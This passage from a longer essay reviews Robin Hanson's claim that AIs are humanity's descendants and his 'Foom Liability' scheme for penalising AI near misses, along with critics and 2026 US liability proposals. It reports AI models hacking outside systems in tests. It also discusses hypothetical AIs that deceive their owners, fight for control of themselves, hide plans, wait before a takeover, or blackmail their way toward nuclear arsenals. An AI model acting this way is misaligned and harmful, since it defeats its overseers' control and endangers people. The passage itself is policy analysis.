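He made the claim most strongly in August, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He wrote that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that instincts telling us to fight them are "a huge evolutionary mistake". To support this, he redefined genes as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. By that definition, most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argued that AIs carry our genes too, because we are giving them tendencies to value things such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build.

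Hanson compared fear of AI to fear of people who settle space. Someone might want to forbid emigration from Earth because space is bigger and its people might one day dominate or even kill those who stayed behind. Hanson thought this reasoning was mistaken, because no space people exist yet and evolution gives nobody a general reason to prefer one kind of future descendant to another.

Readers disputed the biology behind calling AIs our descendants. One described animals that adopt infants at random from across their species and so have more "descendants" without breeding. Natural selection would not favour this habit, because the adopted young do not inherit it. Another asked whether super-intelligent llamas would count as our descendants if humans bred and raised them. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas evolve), accused Hanson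 of failing to make a basic distinction.

Hanson can answer some of this, since his definition treats culture as what is inherited, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But he had said in May that once AIs dominate the economy, their values will keep drifting with less human influence. The inheritance would therefore be least secure when humans depended on it most. Even a perfect inheritance would not settle what people should care about. Selection determines which traits spread, but people don't have to value what it favours, and they already disregard it when they use contraception.

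Some readers doubted that AI descendants would have any experiences. One asked whether a world of automated factories building self-driving Teslas, with no humans left, would be a civilisation with different values or just a loss. Hanson could reply that AIs would have experiences too, since he holds the unusual view, which he shared with Hanania in their podcast conversation, that even Hanania's computer has them. For people who do not share that view, replacement by AIs might mean the end of all experience, and fear of that has nothing to do with disliking strangers.

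### The ancient Greeks and the case for more control

Carlsmith thought the comparison with future humans was Hanson's most interesting point, but he drew a conclusion from it that Hanson did not want. If, without AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world that was worthless by our standards, then anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to exert more control over it, including over future humans.

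Hanson appeals to history, arguing that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of everyone who came after them. Carlsmith replied that this is a bad test, since nearly all creatures are glad that nobody gave them different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad we had not interfered.

A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflecting with full understanding. Aristotle, for example, might come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why, and then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson cannot rely on this argument, because he says reason had only a modest influence on how values changed. He seems to hold that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and also that we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith asked why anyone should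 welcome a future that would horrify them in the same way. He also suspected that Hanson overestimated how horrified the Greeks would be.

People can take more control without freezing today's opinions if they leave room for moral progress they would endorse. Influencing which people come to exist is not brainwashing, though Carlsmith admitted that training an AI raises that worry more seriously. He remained uneasy about the whole enterprise and credited Hanson with noticing why. AI could also make such control last far longer. In *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how ageing, death, rebellion and social change threaten lasting institutions, and how digital error correction could preserve complex goals.

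### Hanson's later worry about drift

Hanson has since become alarmed about changing values himself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a conversation about his essay "Beware Cultural Drift", he said that old people discover the world has changed even in what seem to be its deepest values. That sounds like the fear he attributed to others in April 2023, but he objects to cultures becoming less adaptive, while the people he criticised object to losing what they value. His worry about adaptiveness follows quite naturally from his decision in May 2023 to side with natural selection.

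It has also given him a new reason to welcome AIs. In a later post he described digital minds as a possible source of new, adaptive cultures, and called it inexplicable that some people expect such cultures to soon exterminate biological humans. A reader responded by imagining an AI that wanted only to clean houses, and a future full of spotless, empty houses. Hanson answered that his main criterion was whether digital minds could evolve their own culture. He asked why the reader, who already accepted biological descendants with different values, should be pickier about digital ones. The reader replied that biological descendants still have human minds and emotions, which limit how far their culture can go.

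Hanson has not changed his mind about othering itself. He opened his 25 September 2026 post, "Don't Other AIs", with a summary he had asked the chatbot Grok 4.6 to write of the usual human pattern of othering.

By then, the debate over AI replacing humans had spread well beyond Hanson's blog. Earlier that month, Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warned that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by total well-being, might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. In November, Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, responded to Elon Musk's suggestion that serving as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence would be a good fate for humanity. Zhou also cited Scott Alexander's view that people should let a superintelligence arrange the universe if it were godlike in intelligence and benevolence. Hanson requires less of humanity's successors than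 either the utilitarians or Alexander, since he doesn't need them to be blissful or benevolent.

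## What did Hanson propose instead of a pause?

In the Overcoming Bias post "Foom Liability", Hanson suggested making the owners of AI systems pay heavily for certain limited harms, the kind an AI might do in the course of a failed foom. He wanted a rule that would do a lot of good if the risk of foom is high and little harm if it is low, so that policy would not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. The post dates from about 20 April 2023, four weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. Yudkowsky responded in a tweet early on 21 April, Greenwich time.

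### Penalties for near misses

No court can punish anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Hanson instead proposed making AI owners pay for near misses, in which an AI does real but limited harm and shows some of the features of foom. He thought it plausible that there would be many near misses for every complete catastrophe, because the foom scenario requires so many particular things to happen. An AI might try and fail to hide its plans or to take control of itself, or it might manage both but lack the broad abilities needed to threaten humanity. If owners had to pay more for closer misses, he argued, their efforts to avoid near misses would also make the worst case less likely.

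Hanson's scheme combines three existing legal tools. The first is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm you cause, however careful you were. Courts apply it to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers. Drivers, by contrast, face a negligence standard and pay for an accident only if they were careless. Hanson wanted strict liability for AI because nobody can easily judge how much care is enough to prevent a foom.

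A reader objected that courts reserve strict liability for activities they consider inherently dangerous, not for whatever is unfamiliar. Otherwise, the reader argued, it would have been a tax on the first building made of prestressed concrete. The American rule considers both danger and unfamiliarity. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, summarises it as covering uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The reader is therefore right on the main point, that somebody has to judge AI dangerous before the rule applies. Hanson had hoped the rule would not depend on such judgments.

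Hanson thought near misses called for punitive damages, which courts order on top of the victim's loss as a deterrent, because so much of the possible harm would otherwise go unpunished. Suppose each of a company's accidents causes a loss of 100, and courts punish one in four. If the company pays only for the loss in that one case, it pays 100 for every 400 of harm. If the court sets damages at 400 instead, the company pays for all the harm.

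Hanson would also make insurance compulsory. A company can't lose more than it owns, so damages of ten times its wealth deter it no more than damages equal to its wealth. Under his rule, anyone at substantial risk of liability would have to prove in advance that they could pay.

### The formula

Hanson set the damages by the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount owed and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a number greater than one. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

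1. The AI was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It had a wide scope of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Hanson gave no values for M and F. As an invented example, suppose M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 2. The formula then gives $11 million with none of the conditions present, $176 million with four, and about $2.8 billion with all eight. If F is 3 instead, it gives $72 billion with all eight.

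He hoped that people who liked the general approach could then argue only about M and F. But F has such a large effect that most of the original disagreement would become a disagreement about F. Someone who expects foom would want a high F, and someone who finds it far-fetched would want F barely above 1.

One reader asked how M could be above zero, since everyone would then owe money before doing anything. Under Hanson's definition of a near miss, nobody owes anything unless one party has hurt another whom it had a duty not to hurt, an AI was involved in causing the hurt, and at least one of the eight conditions was present. M makes even a trivial injury expensive when many of the conditions are met. With the invented values, an almost harmless incident that met all eight would cost $256 million.

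Condition five brings fault back into a strict liability rule. The owner has to pay whether or not it was careless, but with F at 2, a finding of negligent monitoring doubles the damages. The court would then have to decide how much monitoring is enough, a question Hanson had used strict liability to avoid.

Several other conditions are hard to classify as simply met or unmet. On a podcast, Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil called the formula "fairly arbitrary". He doubted that all eight conditions deserve equal weight and asked what a court would do with a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He understood that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but he expected a lot of it to remain.

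The Claude models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests show the difficulty. They were agents with a wide scope of tasks, so N would be at least 2. Lawyers could argue about whether Anthropic had monitored them negligently and whether breaking into a computer counts as stealing property. If F is 2, answering yes to both questions would raise what the company owes from four times the base sum to sixteen times.

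Many AI agents now on sale would also meet two of the conditions without doing anything alarming, so an ordinary accident could cost four times the base sum. Hanson told a critic that if near misses were rare, lawsuits would be rare too, and the effect on the industry would be modest. His argument was more plausible in 2023, when few AI systems acted on their own.

The reader who had questioned M also noticed that the exponent gives defendants a strong reason to describe one incident as several. Suppose an AI causes $10 million of harm and meets all eight conditions. If its owner can present this as two incidents, each causing $5 million of harm and meeting four conditions, the owner owes $192 million instead of $2.8 billion.

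In June 2024 Hanson added that victims should not receive much more than their own loss (he wrote D, but must have meant H) and that the rest should go to a more diffuse recipient. Without that change, someone who lost $10 million might collect hundreds of times as much, which would give people an incentive to be harmed by an AI.

### McCluskey's forecast

Yudkowsky's tweet was surprisingly favourable: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." The most detailed reply came in June from Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor. At first he thought foom liability was close to a total ban on advanced AI. On reflection he considered it a modest improvement over any ban or pause that seemed likely.

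McCluskey wanted the world's most ambitious AI laboratories to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He thought that whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians or standards committees would. He was mainly concerned about laboratories that are overconfident about safety but rational enough to respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. Such a laboratory might dismiss the danger of extinction, but its insurer would still charge it for a 5% chance of starting a small war.

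He then guessed what would happen if countries agreed to impose strict liability for accidents resembling foom.

| Outcome | Probability | What McCluskey expected |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to write policies, and expected damage awards keep rising |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Safety researchers gain one to five years, but some developers evade the rule |
| Goldilocks | 10% | Development slows by a year or two, and safety research grows |
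| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford the insurance |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies continue regardless of the cost |

In the Goldilocks case, insurers first ask more than $10 billion for a policy. A year later they sell one for $5 billion, and six months after that they sell several for $3 billion. McCluskey gave the idea a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considered a lot because the situation looked so precarious to him.

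These probabilities are intuitions, as McCluskey said, but the high one he gave to a leaky ban is justified. Any legal definition of risky AI research will leave gaps, and he expected clever startups to find them, as Uber and Airbnb did with the rules for taxis and hotels. The developers who avoid the insurance may well be more reckless than those who buy it. McCluskey also worried that some countries would tolerate insurers who could never pay.

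### Harm that comes too late or costs too much

A commenter objected that liability is for harms, not risks, so a court would have no basis for awarding damages over a near miss that hurts nobody. Hanson's definition does require actual harm. Someone defending him gave the example of a company that lets an AI send emails without limits or supervision. This might immediately lead to a phishing scam, whose victims could sue, but the same carelessness might one day help an AI to engineer a pandemic. The critic became much less hostile after realising that Hanson was proposing extra damages for real injuries.

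However, Hanson's definition requires actual harm, so it excludes some very close misses. McCluskey imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before someone shuts it down, with no clear harm to innocent people. The AI's owner might owe nothing under Hanson's definition, but McCluskey guessed that a penalty of around $10 billion would be right, give or take a factor of ten.

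A harder problem for the scheme is an AI that does no harm until nobody can stop it. In the comments at Overcoming Bias, a reader argued that people who fear foom do not expect near misses. An AI clever enough to attempt a takeover would see that its chances improve if it waits, and if its abilities were growing quickly, it would not have to wait long. Hanson replied with a link to Yudkowsky's tweet, which shows that a leading pessimist saw some use in the scheme but doesn't answer the argument. The incidents of 2026 help Hanson's case a little, since AI systems have caused limited harm before any could cause unlimited harm. Those models were reckless, though, and liability would do much less to deter the release of one that waits to do harm.

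Another reader asked what a company would do if it caught its own AI trying to escape, and thought it would keep quiet. The reply was that firms have to prevent all near misses to prevent the ones that come to light. That gives a company a reason to take precautions in advance, but not to report an attempt it has already stopped. A third person suggested that an insider could bet against the company and leak the story.

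It is also unclear who could pay. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which is where McCluskey's range begins. Filan calculated that such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. Under Hanson's formula, with the invented values for M and F, a harm of only $100 million that met all eight conditions would cost almost $26 billion. Compulsory insurance might therefore stop a company from operating at all, which is why McCluskey had first thought of it as a ban. But a fully insured company no longer has to worry about paying damages, so one reader proposed that it should always pay 20% of them itself.

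Hanson had earlier suggested a different kind of insurance, which would pay out if robots took most jobs. It deals with lost wages, and nobody would have to prove wrongdoing. A reader compared it with foom liability and asked whether insurers would be solvent in such a strange future. Solvency seems easier to arrange for the jobs policy. A world where robots did most of the work would probably be very rich, and an insurer that had invested in the robots could pay its customers, whereas a near catastrophe might leave nobody richer.

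### Weil's version

Weil proposed a similar combination of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he discussed with Filan in April 2024. Filan said that the paper cites "Foom Liability" and that he knew of no earlier scheme like it. Weil said he thought he had talked to Hanson about it. Weil clearly knew Hanson's proposal, but this doesn't show that he got the idea from it.

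Hanson bases punitive damages on the number of warning signs. Weil would estimate the harm that the developer risked but could never have paid for, and spread that sum over the smaller accidents for which victims can collect. In Weil's example, a system has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the second amounts to 8,000 if eight billion people are alive. At $10 million per life, the total is $81 billion.

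Nearly all of that sum comes from the guess about the chance of extinction. If that chance is one in ten million, the total falls to $9 billion. Weil's method is meant to measure the right quantity, but it makes the award depend on the estimate that Hanson wanted to avoid. Weil replied that juries need only be roughly right on average, and that the way a system failed would be some evidence of the risk its makers took.

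Weil also wanted the award to depend on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise companies might learn to eliminate embarrassing small failures without making their systems much safer. Hanson's formula has no such safeguard. But Weil concedes that his scheme would not work very well if developers expected few warning shots, which is also the main weakness of Hanson's.

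Neither version fits existing American law. A victim normally has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and declining to build the system doesn't count. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and have never based them on harm that might have happened. Weil therefore thought legislatures were more likely than judges to make the change. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident, which matters if AI develops too quickly for court cases to keep up.

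### Liability law in 2026

American politicians began to consider the question seriously in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, preferred existing liability law to new rules. But few precedents show how careful developers must be or how to divide blame between them and their users.

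Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley wanted developers to answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. This standard is much weaker than Hanson's rule, because victims would have to prove recklessness. At a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

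Proposals for the states range more widely. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), which had organised the pause letter, published a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harms. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability if they publish safety protocols and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Both bills deal with catastrophes, whereas Hanson would penalise the smaller accidents that resemble them. Under strict liability for catastrophes alone, developers would still owe damages they could not pay.

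Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, cautions that strict liability could leave consumers worse off even if it made AI safer. Many accident victims already have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance covers some of the same injuries again, and consumers pay for it through higher prices. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday accidents. It has less force against Hanson's extra damages, because they are meant to deter and because the people a runaway AI harms may never have bought the product.

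The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined on 19 November, would regulate developers directly. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports from companies building the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Mandatory reports might reveal escape attempts that companies would have reason to hide under liability alone. The emergency power could help in the case Hanson's scheme misses, because the government could act before there was a victim, though it would still have to notice the danger in time.
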